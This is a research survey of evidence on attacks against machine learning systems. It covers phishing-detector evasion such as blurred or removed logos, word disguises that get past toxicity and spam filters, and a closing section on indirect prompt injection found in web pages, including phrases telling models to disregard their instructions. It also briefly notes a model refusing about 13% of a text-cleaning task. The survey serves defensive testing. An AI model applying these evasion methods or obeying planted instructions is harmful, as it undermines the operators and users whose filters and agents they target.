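The website *AI Hacking Incidents* tracks cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI, and grades the evidence for each. The targets usually aren't machine learning systems, but the same grades work for attacks on those systems. An entry is "confirmed" if the model provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that AI was used and has direct evidence, such as logs or recovered prompts. It is "strong" if a credible security firm or agency infers the use of AI from traces such as the style of the code. It is "suspected" if the use of AI is plausible but the evidence is weak, including when the case rests on an attacker's boast.

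In November 2026 the site rated 146 of its 289 entries confirmed, 110 strong and 33 suspected. By its count, 201 entries had one independent publisher, 57 had two or more, and 31 were known only through an incident database. At least 89 of the confirmed entries therefore lacked a second independent publisher. They may still be correct, since a model provider is often the only party with the logs, but outsiders have to trust the provider's account. A team should record the number of independent sources separately from the rating, and count ten news stories based on one company's blog post as one source.

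A team using these grades for attacks on machine learning systems should grade each claim in a report separately. For example, an analyst can confirm that a page with a blurred logo is phishing, but can usually only infer that the phisher blurred the logo to evade a detector.

### Forms for recording incidents

Reports would be easier to judge if they all contained the same kinds of information. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* reports that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC have only six compatible fields. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes a common set of fields that adds the causes and severity of each incident.

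Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, designed a form specifically for security incidents after asking twelve experts what they wanted from one. It has separate parts for the vulnerability and the incident, because one flaw can lead to many incidents and one incident can exploit several flaws. The vulnerability part asks for:

- the model's type, version and intended use
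- where its data, code and learned parameters came from
- the kind of attack, and whether the target was the model or the whole system.

The incident part asks for:

- how people were using the system at the time
- what access the attacker had
- which defences were already in place
- the attacker's intent
- the resulting harm, and whether other systems are at risk.

The question about existing defences is especially useful to a tester, because the answers show which measures have already failed against a real attacker. The form has become the basis for a reporting standard at ETSI, a European standards body. But Bieringer and colleagues define an AI security incident as one that leads to harm, such as injury or damage to property. Taken literally, this excludes attacks that an analyst stops before they cause harm, which a team's own records should include.

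Three of the researchers tested the form by coding the same five incidents. Their agreement, measured as the number of labels they shared divided by all the labels they used, ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. They disagreed most about the type of harm and about whether other systems were at risk. Outsiders would probably agree less, since these coders had helped to design the form. Agreement between ChatGPT and the human coders was lower, at around 0.55.

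Early reviewers called the form bureaucratic and said it asked for information that reporters didn't have or didn't want to share outside the company. Bieringer and colleagues therefore let people skip any question, and have not decided which fields should be required. A company deciding where to send a report can compare forms on the points listed in *FLARE-AI* (2026), including the number of required fields, whether the reporter can stay anonymous and whether the report can become public.

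### One case, two readings

The Proofpoint case shows how much the reader can affect what a report is taken as evidence of. In 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security noticed that Proofpoint's email protection left its scores in the headers of the emails it processed. They sent many emails through it, collected the scores and trained a neural network to predict them from the words in each email. They then searched this copy for words that affected the score. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" made an email look safer, while "software" and "unsub" made it look worse. MITRE records that the researchers used what they learned to write malicious emails that got past the real product.

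| Question | A reader who follows MITRE | A reader who follows Raff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed system? | Yes | Yes |
| Real motive? | No, an exercise | No, and a criminal would gain little |
| Success? | Yes, the emails bypassed the product | Only against one part of it |
| What failed? | The exposed scores, then the model | The model; the other layers still worked |
| Attacker's knowledge? | Scores from the headers, but not the model itself | Gray-box |
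| Evidence? | Good that it worked; none of criminal use | The same |

The first reader would give this case a high priority, because spammers would want such an attack and could repeat it cheaply. The second reader would give it a low priority. Raff and colleagues classify the case inconsistently, both as an attack that nobody would have reason to carry out and as one that criminals would have clear reason to carry out.

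The readers mainly disagree about whether the malicious emails would have reached an inbox. MITRE's account relies on material from the researchers who built the attack, while Raff and colleagues cite Proofpoint's own response for the claim that the other layers still worked. The researchers and Proofpoint both had an interest in the answer. The team should record both readings and note that a test of the full product would show which is correct. In the meantime, a company with a similar product can stop putting its scores in email headers, which is worth doing whichever reading is correct.

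## What attackers did to phishing detectors

Phishing pages are the best-documented case of evasion. Researchers have read the logs of a commercial detector, run other detectors on hundreds of thousands of real phishing pages, and shown members of the public some of the evasive pages from the logs. Together, these studies give a fairly good idea of what phishers do and how well it works.

### One month of uncertain pages

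In December 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues described a phishing detector's logs from July of that year. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and marked 9,174 as uncertain, less than 5% of the total. Two researchers independently reviewed about half of these, met regularly to settle disagreements, and stopped once they had found 100 evasive pages. They then recorded what the phisher seemed to have done to each one.

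| What the phisher did | Pages |
|---|---|
| Restyled the company name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the logo or name | 20 |
| Left out the company name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Duplicated forms or images | 10 |
| Put a pattern in the background | 8 |
| Disguised the words "log in" | 6 |
| Masked part of the page | 3 |

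The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks. Six pages, for example, had neither a logo nor a company name.

Blurring and cropping work against text-recognition software, which relies on the edges and shapes of letters. Blurring softens the edges and runs neighbouring letters together, while cropping removes part of a letter or part of the name. The software then returns the wrong text or none, and the detector can't match it to a company. A person can still recognise a familiar logo from its colour and general shape. Phishers have used tricks like this for decades, and disguised words, such as the "Passwrd" one page asked for, work in much the same way.

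Similar tricks still seem to work in email. In *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025) searched 386 phishing emails for ten ways of disguising the message body. The spam filter tended to rate emails with text inside an image as safer. This is only a correlation in a small sample, from one filter configuration.

The table can't show which trick works best, because the sample excluded pages that the detector confidently passed or confidently blocked. Cropping might appear less often than restyled names because fewer phishers crop, because cropped pages usually get blocked, or because they usually get through.

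### Proving how someone made a page

None of the 100 pages looked like the product of a gradient-based attack, but nobody can rule out that some were. A screenshot doesn't record how the phisher chose the pixels. Someone could have blurred a logo by eye, or used a program to find the blur that best evaded a model. Apruzzese and colleagues say the only way to be certain is to ask the attacker, though they hope that forensic methods will eventually help. They base their own conclusion mainly on cost, because simple changes work and a phisher has little reason to pay for complicated ones.

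The way the pages were chosen may also have hidden gradient-based attacks. The researchers looked at each screenshot and judged whether it could be a deliberate evasion. A gradient-based attack can make changes too small to see, so a page altered that way might have looked like an ordinary phishing page that the detector had trouble classifying for some other reason. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that simple tricks are common than that gradient-based attacks are absent.

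Phishing kits, the ready-made packages criminals use to set up fake sites quickly, partly get round this because they contain the phisher's code as well as the finished page. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) examined 1,300 kits and found that most relied on simple, well-known techniques and that their evasion methods had hardly changed over the years. This supports the argument about cost but doesn't prove it, since a phisher could compute an altered logo on another machine and put only the finished image in the kit.

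### Seven detectors on real phishing pages

The commercial detector's logs cover one product for one month. In a study that appeared at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, Ji and colleagues tested seven detectors from published research, using web pages from July 2021 to July 2023.

Phishpedia, one of the seven, finds the logo in a screenshot of the page and compares it with a reference list of logos. If the similarity score is high enough, it checks whether the page's web address belongs to the company that owns the logo, and reports phishing if it doesn't. PhishIntention does the same but reports a page only if it also asks for a password or similar details, and it uses text recognition to help with logos made of words. DynaPhish adds a Google search to identify companies missing from the list. Involution compares logos with a different kind of neural network, and PhishZoo uses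 an older method of matching images. VisualPhishNet and EMD compare the whole screenshot, not just the logo, with screenshots of genuine sites.

The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that pools reports of phishing, supplied 15.7 million addresses. The researchers' crawler could open only 6.1 million, mostly because servers had shut down or the connection failed. The team grouped screenshots of the pages by appearance, kept the groups with more than 20 members and labelled them by hand, which left about 2.2 million pages in 4,190 groups. They then randomly selected up to 1,000 pages from each group, for a total of 451,514.

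The limit of 1,000 stops a few mass-produced designs from dominating the results. But users meet those designs most often, so the detection rates aren't the rates a user would experience. The sample excludes one-off designs, which would not have formed a group of more than 20, and pages that nobody reported. It may also under-represent pages that hide from automated visitors. *PhishLumos* (2025), a study of 6,020 phishing addresses verified by analysts at Japan's national incident response team, found that automated tools often failed to retrieve the phishing content, which would leave an image classifier with no image to check.

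Six of the detectors ran on all 451,514 pages. DynaPhish was too slow and its searches were too expensive for that, so it ran on one page from each group.

| Detector | Caught, brands on its list | Caught, all brands | False alarms on genuine pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishpedia | 88% | 70% | 16% |
| Involution | 85% | 67% | 4% |
| PhishIntention | 66% | 53% | 0% |
| PhishZoo | 86% | 86% | 94% |
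| VisualPhishNet | 41% | 41% | 14% |
| EMD | 31% | 30% | 26% |
| DynaPhish | not tested | 22% (smaller sample) | 0% |

The researchers measured false alarms on 2,500 genuine pages, which were monthly copies of 100 popular sites. PhishZoo flagged 86% of the phishing pages but an even higher share of the genuine ones. It named the right company on only 29% of the phishing pages that imitated brands on its list.

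Ji and colleagues found that the detectors performed 20.7% worse overall than their makers had reported on curated datasets. Some of the fall came from including a wider range of companies in the test, rather than from clever attackers. Logo-based detectors did much worse on pages imitating companies that weren't on their lists, which any deployed detector would encounter. Phishpedia caught 88% of pages imitating listed companies but only about 31% of the rest, a figure calculated from the study's totals.

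Phishpedia missed many phishing pages when its reference list contained only outdated logos for some companies. The detection rates in the table come from an updated list, to which the researchers had added newer versions of the companies' logos, except for DynaPhish, which used the original list. Adding only 103 images to the original 3,064 raised Phishpedia's detection rate for pages imitating listed companies from 74% to 88%, and it caught about 42,000 more phishing pages.

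### How the missed pages got through

The researchers then examined 6,000 failures, 1,000 from each detector except DynaPhish, which they left out because it resembles PhishIntention. They concluded that phishing pages got past the detectors in three ways.

Some attackers exploited the order of a detector's checks. PhishIntention assumes that a phishing page asks for credentials, so a page that shows a QR code instead can evade detection. In the sample with one page per group, 2,155 of the 4,190 pages had no form that asked for credentials. In 377 of PhishIntention's 1,000 failures, the logo looked right and the detector located it correctly. PhishIntention ruled out all but 28 of these pages at its other checks, which cover the form and the proportions of the logo. Better recognition of altered logos would not have helped with those pages.

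Other pages had logos that looked genuine to a person but scored slightly too low to count as a match. Phishpedia missed 206 such pages, 190 of which scored between 0.6 and its threshold of 0.83. Ji and colleagues suggest that attackers may be adjusting logos to stay below the threshold. That is possible, but the scores are weak evidence for it. Every missed page in this group scored below the threshold by definition, and a logo that closely resembles the original would probably score fairly high even if nobody had adjusted it. An unusually large number of pages just below the threshold, compared with just above it, would be stronger evidence.

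The remaining pages had obvious differences. Among Phishpedia's 1,000 failures, 157 had an unusual background behind the logo, 88 had no logo and 58 had a logo in a different colour. Extra text on the page was a particular problem for Involution. It interfered with the component that finds the logo and accounted for 153 failures.

Ji and colleagues describe all of these as evasion strategies. Their list is a good guide to what defeats these detectors, but it does not reliably show what phishers intended. The largest group of visible differences among Phishpedia's failures, 194 pages, were logos missing from the reference list, and a phisher who copies a company's current logo isn't evading anything. The list also includes cookie notices and other pop-ups, which many genuine sites have.

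### Visible and computed changes to logos

Because real pages differ in many ways at once, the researchers also ran a controlled test in which they altered only the logos in screenshots of 110 companies' genuine pages. Thirteen kinds of visible change, such as recolouring, blurring and changing capital letters, produced 6,528 images. Five computed attacks produced another 544. Three of these attacks were gradient-based, including the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, and two used neural networks trained to generate deceptive logos.

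The results of this test depend heavily on the web address. When Ji and colleagues first paired the altered screenshots with the companies' genuine addresses, Phishpedia flagged only 14% of the visible changes. Phishpedia is designed not to flag a page at a company's own address, so the low figure mostly reflects its design, though Ji and colleagues treat it as a serious weakness. They also tested Phishpedia and PhishIntention with lookalike addresses such as "faceb00k", which is closer to real phishing. The table below uses those results for these two detectors.

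| Detector | Flagged, unaltered logo | Flagged, visible changes | Flagged, computed changes | Most effective visible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishpedia | 68% | 53% | 59% | Logo removed (11% flagged) |
| PhishIntention | 24% | 19% | 21% | Logo removed (1%) |
| Involution | no comparable figure | 64% | 75% | Logo removed (3%) |
| DynaPhish | no comparable figure | 19% | 24% | Logo removed (1%) |
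| VisualPhishNet | 27% | 26% | 29% | Logo recoloured (22%) |
| EMD | 50% | 49% | 48% | Part of logo removed (44%) |
| PhishZoo | 74% | 97% | 98% | Logo blurred (93%) |

The first four detectors in the table caught fewer of the visible changes than of the computed ones. The averages understate the difference because they include many changes that did almost nothing, such as rotating the logo by a degree. Phishpedia flagged 18% of recoloured logos, 32% of blurred ones, 35% of those in a new font and 36% of those with different capitals. It flagged between 53% and 62% for each of the five computed attacks. Weighting each kind of visible change equally lowers its average for them from 53% to about 46%.

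The logo had little effect on VisualPhishNet and EMD because it is a small part of the screenshot. This makes them hard to fool with a logo but not very useful otherwise. PhishZoo flagged nearly everything, as before.

The researchers computed the changes on one model and tried them on others. An attacker with a copy of the detector could compute changes for that exact model and would probably do better. For an attacker without a copy, recolouring a logo was easier and more effective. The researchers didn't test the altered logos on users. Instead, they checked 500 images themselves to make sure that the changes weren't too obvious.

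### Newer pages and newer detectors

In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, two members of the team, Ji and Kim (2025), later repeated part of the work on 19,131 phishing pages from January to September 2024. Phishpedia caught 35% of the pages and PhishIntention caught 28%. When they added 190 companies to the reference lists, the figures rose to 43% and 32%.

The original lists covered only 53 of the companies in the new dataset, the researchers set a stricter threshold for Phishpedia, and they kept at most three pages of each design, so the results don't show that phishers had become much better at evasion since 2023. About 89% of the pages had a logo, but only 46.5% had both a logo and a login form. PhishIntention needs both, so it could have caught at most about half of the pages, however good its image recognition was.

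General-purpose language models did much better when given the screenshot, the address and the page's code. GPT-4.1 caught 94% of the phishing pages and Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 90%. GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 3% of 243 genuine pages and was unsure about another 22%, so a company using it this way would need many analysts. It was also about five times slower than Phishpedia. When the language models passed a phishing page, they had usually found no sign of phishing, which suggests plain pages could be a problem for them too.

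Phishing pages without logos are already a problem for detectors that look for them. *TraceScope* describes a page aimed at Korean speakers that had fields for an email address and password and a warning that the account was restricted, but no company name or logo. The TraceScope system, which also examines what a page's code does, caught only 56% of pages without logos, though this was far more than the detectors it was compared with caught.

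Phishers may start producing pages with missing or wrong logos without trying to evade detection. *PhishGen* (2026) tested phishing pages that researchers had generated with language models. The pages matched the imitated company's text 84% of the time but its logo only 18% of the time, and Phishpedia flagged just 15.5% of them. These results show what phishers could produce with a language model, but not how many do so. When people judged how similar a page looked to the real one, a missing or broken logo was the third most common reason they gave.

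### What people notice

A phishing page has to get past the detector and then fool a person. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) measured how well pages designed to evade detectors fool people. They recruited 470 people in the United States in July and August 2023 and divided them into two equal groups. Everyone saw screenshots of 15 pages that belonged to or imitated 15 well-known companies. Seven pages were genuine and eight were phishing pages. One group saw eight ordinary phishing pages, while the other saw four evasive pages made in the laboratory and four made by real phishers.

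The real evasive pages came from the 100 that Apruzzese and colleagues collected. Yuan and colleagues wrongly describe all 9,174 uncertain pages as missed by the detector, which had sent them to analysts. The researchers made the laboratory pages by training their own detector on features of web page code, then altering phishing pages until it no longer flagged them.

| Type of phishing page | Share of viewings in which people recognised it |
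|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 51% |
| Evasive, made by real phishers | 63% |
| Evasive, made in the laboratory: spelling mistakes added | 85% |
| Evasive, made in the laboratory: background image, footer images or visible password | 50–56% |

The two groups were about equally good at recognising genuine pages, at 86% and 88%, so the higher figures for evasive pages probably don't come from one group being more suspicious. A statistical model that allowed for differences between participants gave similar results. Compared with an ordinary phishing page, the odds of recognition were about 1.6 times as high for a real evasive page and about 5.6 times as high for a page with added spelling mistakes.

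People rarely noticed the laboratory changes other than spelling mistakes. Only 3 of the 89 comments on pages with a new background mentioned the background, although it was the largest change on the page. People recognised 58% of the pages with extra footer images when the whole page fitted on the screen, but only 27% when seeing the images required scrolling.

A change that helps a phishing page get past the detector can also make it less convincing to people. The number of people fooled depends on the chance that the page gets through multiplied by the chance that a person who sees it believes it. An ordinary page fooled people in 49% of viewings and a real evasive page in 37%, so the evasive page has to get past the detector about 1.3 times as often to fool as many people. A page with added spelling mistakes fooled people in only 15% of viewings, so it would have to get through more than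 three times as often. If a detector let through a tenth of ordinary phishing pages, it would have to let through about a third of the misspelled ones for the phisher to do equally well. Changing the background loses the phisher almost no victims, so even a small improvement in evasion would make it worthwhile.

Those ratios are rough. The participants knew the study was about phishing, which probably made them more careful than usual, and they couldn't see the web addresses. There were only 28 real evasive pages, imitating eight companies, and half of the pages imitated Google or AT&T. The real evasive pages also differed from the ordinary ones in other ways. In comments on these pages, people mentioned the text (22%), the layout (18%) and what the page asked them to do (16%) more often than the logo (9%). Some of the real phishers may have built poor pages, and a blurred logo on a well-made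 page might fool as many people as the original logo.

### What a detector team should test first

A team that runs a logo-based detector should first update its list of reference logos, even though an outdated list isn't an attack. Engineers can add the current logos of the most imitated companies and rerun the detector on the phishing pages it missed. This takes little work and removes failures that would otherwise look like evasion.

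The next tests should use pages with no logo or no company name, and pages without an ordinary login form. Removing the logo was the most effective visible change against four of the seven detectors, and phishers already do it. Missing forms affected about half of the designs that Ji and colleagues collected. Better logo recognition won't solve either problem, so detectors need other evidence, such as the page's text, code and address.

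The team should next test blurred, cropped, recoloured and restyled logos. It should put them on realistic pages with lookalike addresses, run the pages through the whole product, and count how many it blocks, sends to analysts and passes. It makes sense to start with changes that people overlook. Heavy spelling mistakes can wait, because fewer people believe pages that contain them.

On this evidence, testing gradient-based attacks on the image classifiers is a lower priority for a company whose detector is private and gives phishers no scores. A company that has built its product on published code should test them sooner. Phishpedia's code is public, for example, so a phisher could use a copy to compute changes that evade detection without sending the company any pages.

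## How people disguise words to get past text filters

Spammers and abusive commenters disguise words for the same reason phishers disguise logos. Disguised words are easier to study than phishing pages because many appear in public comments, which researchers can collect in large numbers.

### What a disguise does to the text

Before a language model processes a message, software splits the text into units called tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed vocabulary. Older filters use whole words as tokens and treat any word outside the vocabulary as unknown. Most newer models split an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces that are in the vocabulary. For example, "stupid" might be a single token that appeared in thousands of insults during training, while "stuupid" might become "stu", "up" and "id", which rarely appeared together in an insult.

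| Disguise | Example | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling or repeated letters | "stuupid", "diiirty" | Fragments, or an unknown word |
| Look-alike characters | "ign0rant", "Bîtcoin" | Fragments that include a digit or rare character |
| Inserted symbols | "de-pres-sion" | The pieces between the symbols |
| Spaced letters | "f r e e" | Single letters |
| Odd capitals | "democRATs" | Fragments, if the model distinguishes capitals |
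| Sound-alikes | "88" for "bye-bye" in Chinese | Familiar tokens with the wrong meaning |
| Hidden text | Invisible characters inside a word, or harmless words in white | Fragments, or a message that seems mostly harmless |

Google (2023) lists look-alike characters, invisible characters and keyword stuffing among the tricks people use against classifiers in services such as Gmail and YouTube. Attackers also use hidden text for prompt injection.

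### Collecting 600,000 real spellings

*Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes ANTHRO, a program that attacks text classifiers with spellings people have actually used. The researchers gathered about 18 million texts from nine sources, including tweets, search queries and comments on Wikipedia, Reddit and news sites. They chose sources with a lot of abuse because disguised words were likely to be common there. ANTHRO then worked in four steps.

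1. It gave every word a code for its sound, using an extended version of Soundex, a method for matching surnames in old records. Soundex keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530.
2. It treated look-alikes such as "0" and "o" as the same character, which ordinary Soundex can't do. It could also keep the first two characters of a word instead of one, so that fewer unrelated words shared a code.
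3. It stored all the spellings with the same code together. "Democrats" and "demokRATs" share the code DE5263.
4. To find variants of a word, it looked up the code and kept only the spellings within a set number of single-character edits. Ignoring capitals, "demokRATs" is one edit from "democrats", while "dirrrty" is two from "dirty".

This produced more than 600,000 variants. Most were not abusive, and the program can't distinguish disguised words from typing errors, so the total is not a count of attempts to evade a filter.

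### Human-written and invented disguises compared

To attack a comment, ANTHRO first ranks the words in it by how much each one affects the classifier's decision. It replaces the most influential word with the variant that lowers the classifier's confidence most, then moves to the next word, and stops when the decision changes. The attacker needs the classifier's scores but not its code.

Le and colleagues tried this on BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language models that they had trained to detect toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. They compared ANTHRO with three programs that generate disguises by rule. TextBugger mostly imitates typing errors, VIPER adds accents, and DeepWordBug uses look-alike characters. They also repeated the attacks after cleaning the text by removing accents, converting look-alikes to ordinary letters and running a spelling corrector. The table gives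 average success rates across the three tasks, calculated from the study's figures.

| Program | BERT | BERT, cleaned text | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, cleaned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO (human-written) | 75% | 63% | 85% | 84% |
| TextBugger | 83% | 69% | 79% | 64% |
| DeepWordBug | 58% | 2% | 44% | 2% |
| VIPER | 7% | 11% | almost 100% | 11% |

VIPER almost always fooled RoBERTa and rarely fooled BERT, because this version of BERT strips accents before it splits the text into tokens and RoBERTa doesn't. A team can therefore block some disguises with a few lines of code that strip accents, although this can merge different words in languages that use accents. ANTHRO fooled RoBERTa more often than BERT, partly because RoBERTa distinguishes capitals from lowercase letters and people often use capitals in their disguises.

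On BERT, TextBugger was more effective than the human-written disguises. The success rates in the paper's abstract, 83% on BERT and 91% on RoBERTa, come from a combined attack that could use variants from both ANTHRO and TextBugger.

The clearer advantage of the human-written variants was that people could still understand them. Le and colleagues showed people pairs of disguised comments that had both fooled BERT, one from ANTHRO and one from TextBugger. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, crowd workers scored ANTHRO 0.82 for preserving the meaning and 0.71 for looking human-written, and professional annotators scored it 0.75 and 0.70. Each figure rests on only about 50 comparisons, but the reasons people gave are convincing. TextBugger had turned "dumb" into "dub" and "garbage" into "garage", changes that still count towards an attack success rate even though the insult has disappeared.

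The researchers then retrained BERT with human-written variants from a separate collection of 34 million news comments. ANTHRO's average success rate fell from 75% to 35%, but the combined attack still succeeded 72% of the time on toxic comments and 67% on cyberbullying. A classifier that used only the sound of each word reduced ANTHRO's success to about 10%, but the combined attack succeeded against it 86% of the time on toxic comments and 92% on cyberbullying. Training on disguises written by people helped mainly against that kind of disguise, so a team that expects attackers to use programs like TextBugger also needs variants from those programs in its training data.

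### Test sets and current models

Ye, Le and Lee (2025), in *NoisyHate*, built a fixed test set for moderation models from human-written variants. They inserted five kinds of real disguise into clean comments and had crowd workers check the results. Of 2,120 sentences, 1,339 passed. The resulting posts are artificial, because the person who coined a spelling didn't write the comment around it. The first version of *NoisyHate* (2023) found that the disguises still worked against BERT, RoBERTa and Perspective, a free Google service that scores comments for toxicity.

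Guo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Pronunciation*, tested newer models on whole comments that people had posted. They collected 500 comments from the Chinese social media platform RedNote in which users had replaced words with similar-sounding ones. Half of the comments were offensive. In one example, a sentence about a building being sheltered from the wind sounds like "this idiot has gone crazy".

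OpenAI's o3-mini had the best overall score. It caught 54% of the offensive comments and wrongly flagged 19 of the 250 harmless ones. GPT-4o caught 44% and wrongly flagged 6. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered its detection rate to 37%, apparently because it reasoned at length about the literal meaning. Giving it the pronunciation of each comment in Latin letters raised the rate to 50%. The models had the most trouble when users swapped one Chinese character for another, which leaves a sentence of ordinary words that looks normal.

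Models have improved a great deal since then and may well do better on these comments, but the 2026 tests of newer systems use disguises that researchers designed. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, found that thirteen widely used moderation systems missed almost all of a set of specially laid-out messages that most people recognised as harmful. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that TextBugger succeeded in 89% of its attacks on Perspective, using an average of 193 queries for each text, which is more than most commenters would try. A determined attacker can evidently still get harmful text past current filters, but there is much less evidence on how well those filters handle ordinary users' disguises.

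### RETVec in Gmail

Google's defence against disguised words changes how the spam filter represents text. The method, RETVec (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), has no fixed vocabulary. It takes up to 16 characters of each word, converts each character's Unicode number into binary digits, and passes them through a small neural network that outputs 256 numbers for the word. Google trained this network on words from 157 languages, most of them with random typing errors added, until misspelt versions of a word produced numbers close to those of the original. The spam classifier should therefore receive very similar numbers for "stuupid" and "stupid".

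Google designed RETVec with spammers' tricks in mind, but the errors used to train it are synthetic rather than taken from a list of real disguises. In a laboratory test on classifying news stories, three attack programs, including TextBugger, succeeded 45% of the time against a small classifier that used RETVec and 71% of the time when the same classifier used SentencePiece, a common way of splitting text into pieces.

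Google announced that RETVec had improved Gmail's spam detection rate by 38%, reduced false alarms by 19.4% and cut the model's use of Google's AI chips by 83%. The 38% is the reduction in missed spam. Bursztein and colleagues compared two versions of a Gmail spam model on Google's internal test data, at a setting that wrongly flags 0.80% of legitimate mail. RETVec increased the share of spam caught by about 0.51 percentage points. Together, these figures imply that the share of spam missed fell from about 1.3% to about 0.8%.

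That is still a large number of emails for a service of Gmail's size, and the saving in computing would justify the change even if detection had stayed the same. But Google has not published separate results for disguised and ordinary spam, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from recognising disguises. RETVec processes one word at a time, so it may do little against words written with spaces between the letters.

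### What invented disguises miss

Many invented disguises don't occur in practice. Le and colleagues generated variants of about 3,000 offensive words and searched for them in 34 million news comments. Only 7% of TextBugger's variants appeared in the comments, and less than 0.3% of VIPER's and DeepWordBug's. ANTHRO's variants came from real text, but even then only 56% appeared. Spellings evidently differ from one site to another, so a team will learn most from comments on its own platform.

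Real disguises can be easier to handle than invented ones. For *BitAbuse*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 26,591 sentences with look-alike characters from scam emails that people reported between 2017 and 2022. The scammers mostly replaced vowels, and also used invisible control characters that earlier research had overlooked. A spelling corrector restored 89% of the words in these sentences, compared with 71% in sentences disguised by VIPER. A small model trained for the task restored 99.8% of the words in the real sentences and 95% in the VIPER sentences. It still restored 97% of the words in the real sentences after training on only 1% of them, possibly because scammers reuse the same text. GPT-4o mini restored only 72%, and on the combined dataset it refused to process about 13% of the sentences because of their content. A team that plans to clean abusive text with a general-purpose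 language model should check for refusals first.

Invented disguises for Chinese words tend to be too easy. Guo and colleagues explain that rule-based test sets usually replace a character with one that sounds the same apart from tone, while real users often choose words that sound only roughly similar. Their collection also includes harmless posts that use the same tricks, such as writing the Chinese for "Miss Li" in place of the word for "understand". A filter that treats every odd spelling as abuse would block these posts, and a test set made only from disguised insults wouldn't reveal the problem.

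### How a list of disguises ages

Filters learn to recognise old disguises. *NoisyHate* lists examples from earlier research that once fooled Perspective but no longer did by 2022. But users can create a new spelling just by repeating another letter. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes a continuing spiral in which people change their wording to avoid moderation while trying to stay understandable to a wide audience.

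Some of the new forms are entirely different words. "Unalive", a common substitute for "kill", sounds nothing like it, so a program like ANTHRO would never connect the two. A team has to find such words by reading recent posts and user complaints. It should also record when it first saw each one, so that it knows how old its examples are before it generates more variants for testing.

Published test results are also becoming harder to use. Perspective API will close after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) warn that the closure will leave benchmarks nobody can update and results nobody can reproduce. A team that compares its filter with Perspective should save Perspective's scores on its test set before the service closes.

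## What has been found in attacks on language models and agents

The hidden text that spammers use against filters can also carry instructions to a language model. A chatbot that searches the web may read these instructions, as may an agent (a language model that can take actions such as sending an email or running a program). Two teams searched billions of public web pages for such instructions and published their results in April 2026.

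### A search of 1.2 billion pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) used about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Their sample contained 1.2 billion pages from 24.8 million hosts, which are named web servers that usually correspond to one website each. Running a language model over that many pages would have cost too much, so the researchers searched for fixed phrases.

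1. They collected phrases from earlier research, industry reports and published demonstrations, such as ones telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions. They then swapped in other verbs and nouns to make variants, which brought the list to 3,963 phrases.
2. They searched every page for all the phrases at once. They also looked for the phrases in Censys and Shodan, two search engines that index servers connected to the internet. The three sources produced 31,206 matches.
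3. They removed matches that weren't instructions to a machine, such as tutorials and news stories about prompt injection. Two reviewers labelled groups of similar matches, opened representative pages in a browser and checked the remaining cases one by one. This left 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts.

The reviewers rejected 57% of the matches from Common Crawl but only 1% of those from Censys and Shodan. Most of the Censys and Shodan matches were in HTTP headers, which contain information that a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display. The researchers accepted every match in a header without further review, because such phrases have no ordinary reason to be there.

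### Who planted the instructions

Only the Common Crawl results can be used to estimate how common injections are, because Censys and Shodan returned only matches, with no totals to compare them to. In Common Crawl, the researchers found injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million, and on 285 hosts, or about 11 per million. The two rates are similar, but who appears to be responsible differs greatly depending on whether pages or hosts are counted.

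| Who planted the instruction | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| People posting job adverts, product listings and similar content | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users writing comments or forum posts | 220 | 127 | 81 |

Users account for about 1% of the pages but 28% of the hosts. An operator can put an instruction on every page of a site by changing one setting, so 7,491 pages may reflect fewer than 200 decisions. For job adverts, counting hosts may understate the number of decisions, because many people may have independently posted the 2,058 adverts and listings on the 25 hosts.

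A team that wants to know how often its agent will meet an injection should count pages. To estimate how many people are planting injections, it should count hosts when the site's operator planted them and pages when they came in adverts. Outsiders planted the injections on 106 of the 285 hosts, so a list of trusted websites gives an agent limited protection.

### What the instructions were for

The next table covers all three sources. Some injections appear under more than one aim.

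| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make a bot reveal itself | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the model's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, and protecting material and detecting bots as defensive. This distinction is doubtful in practice, because a site owner who tells visiting models to output random numbers may only want companies to stop copying the site. The researchers conclude that most of the instructions are aimed at crawlers and scrapers. Few of them look like crime, but they are still attacks on machine learning systems because they work against the interests of whoever runs the scraper.

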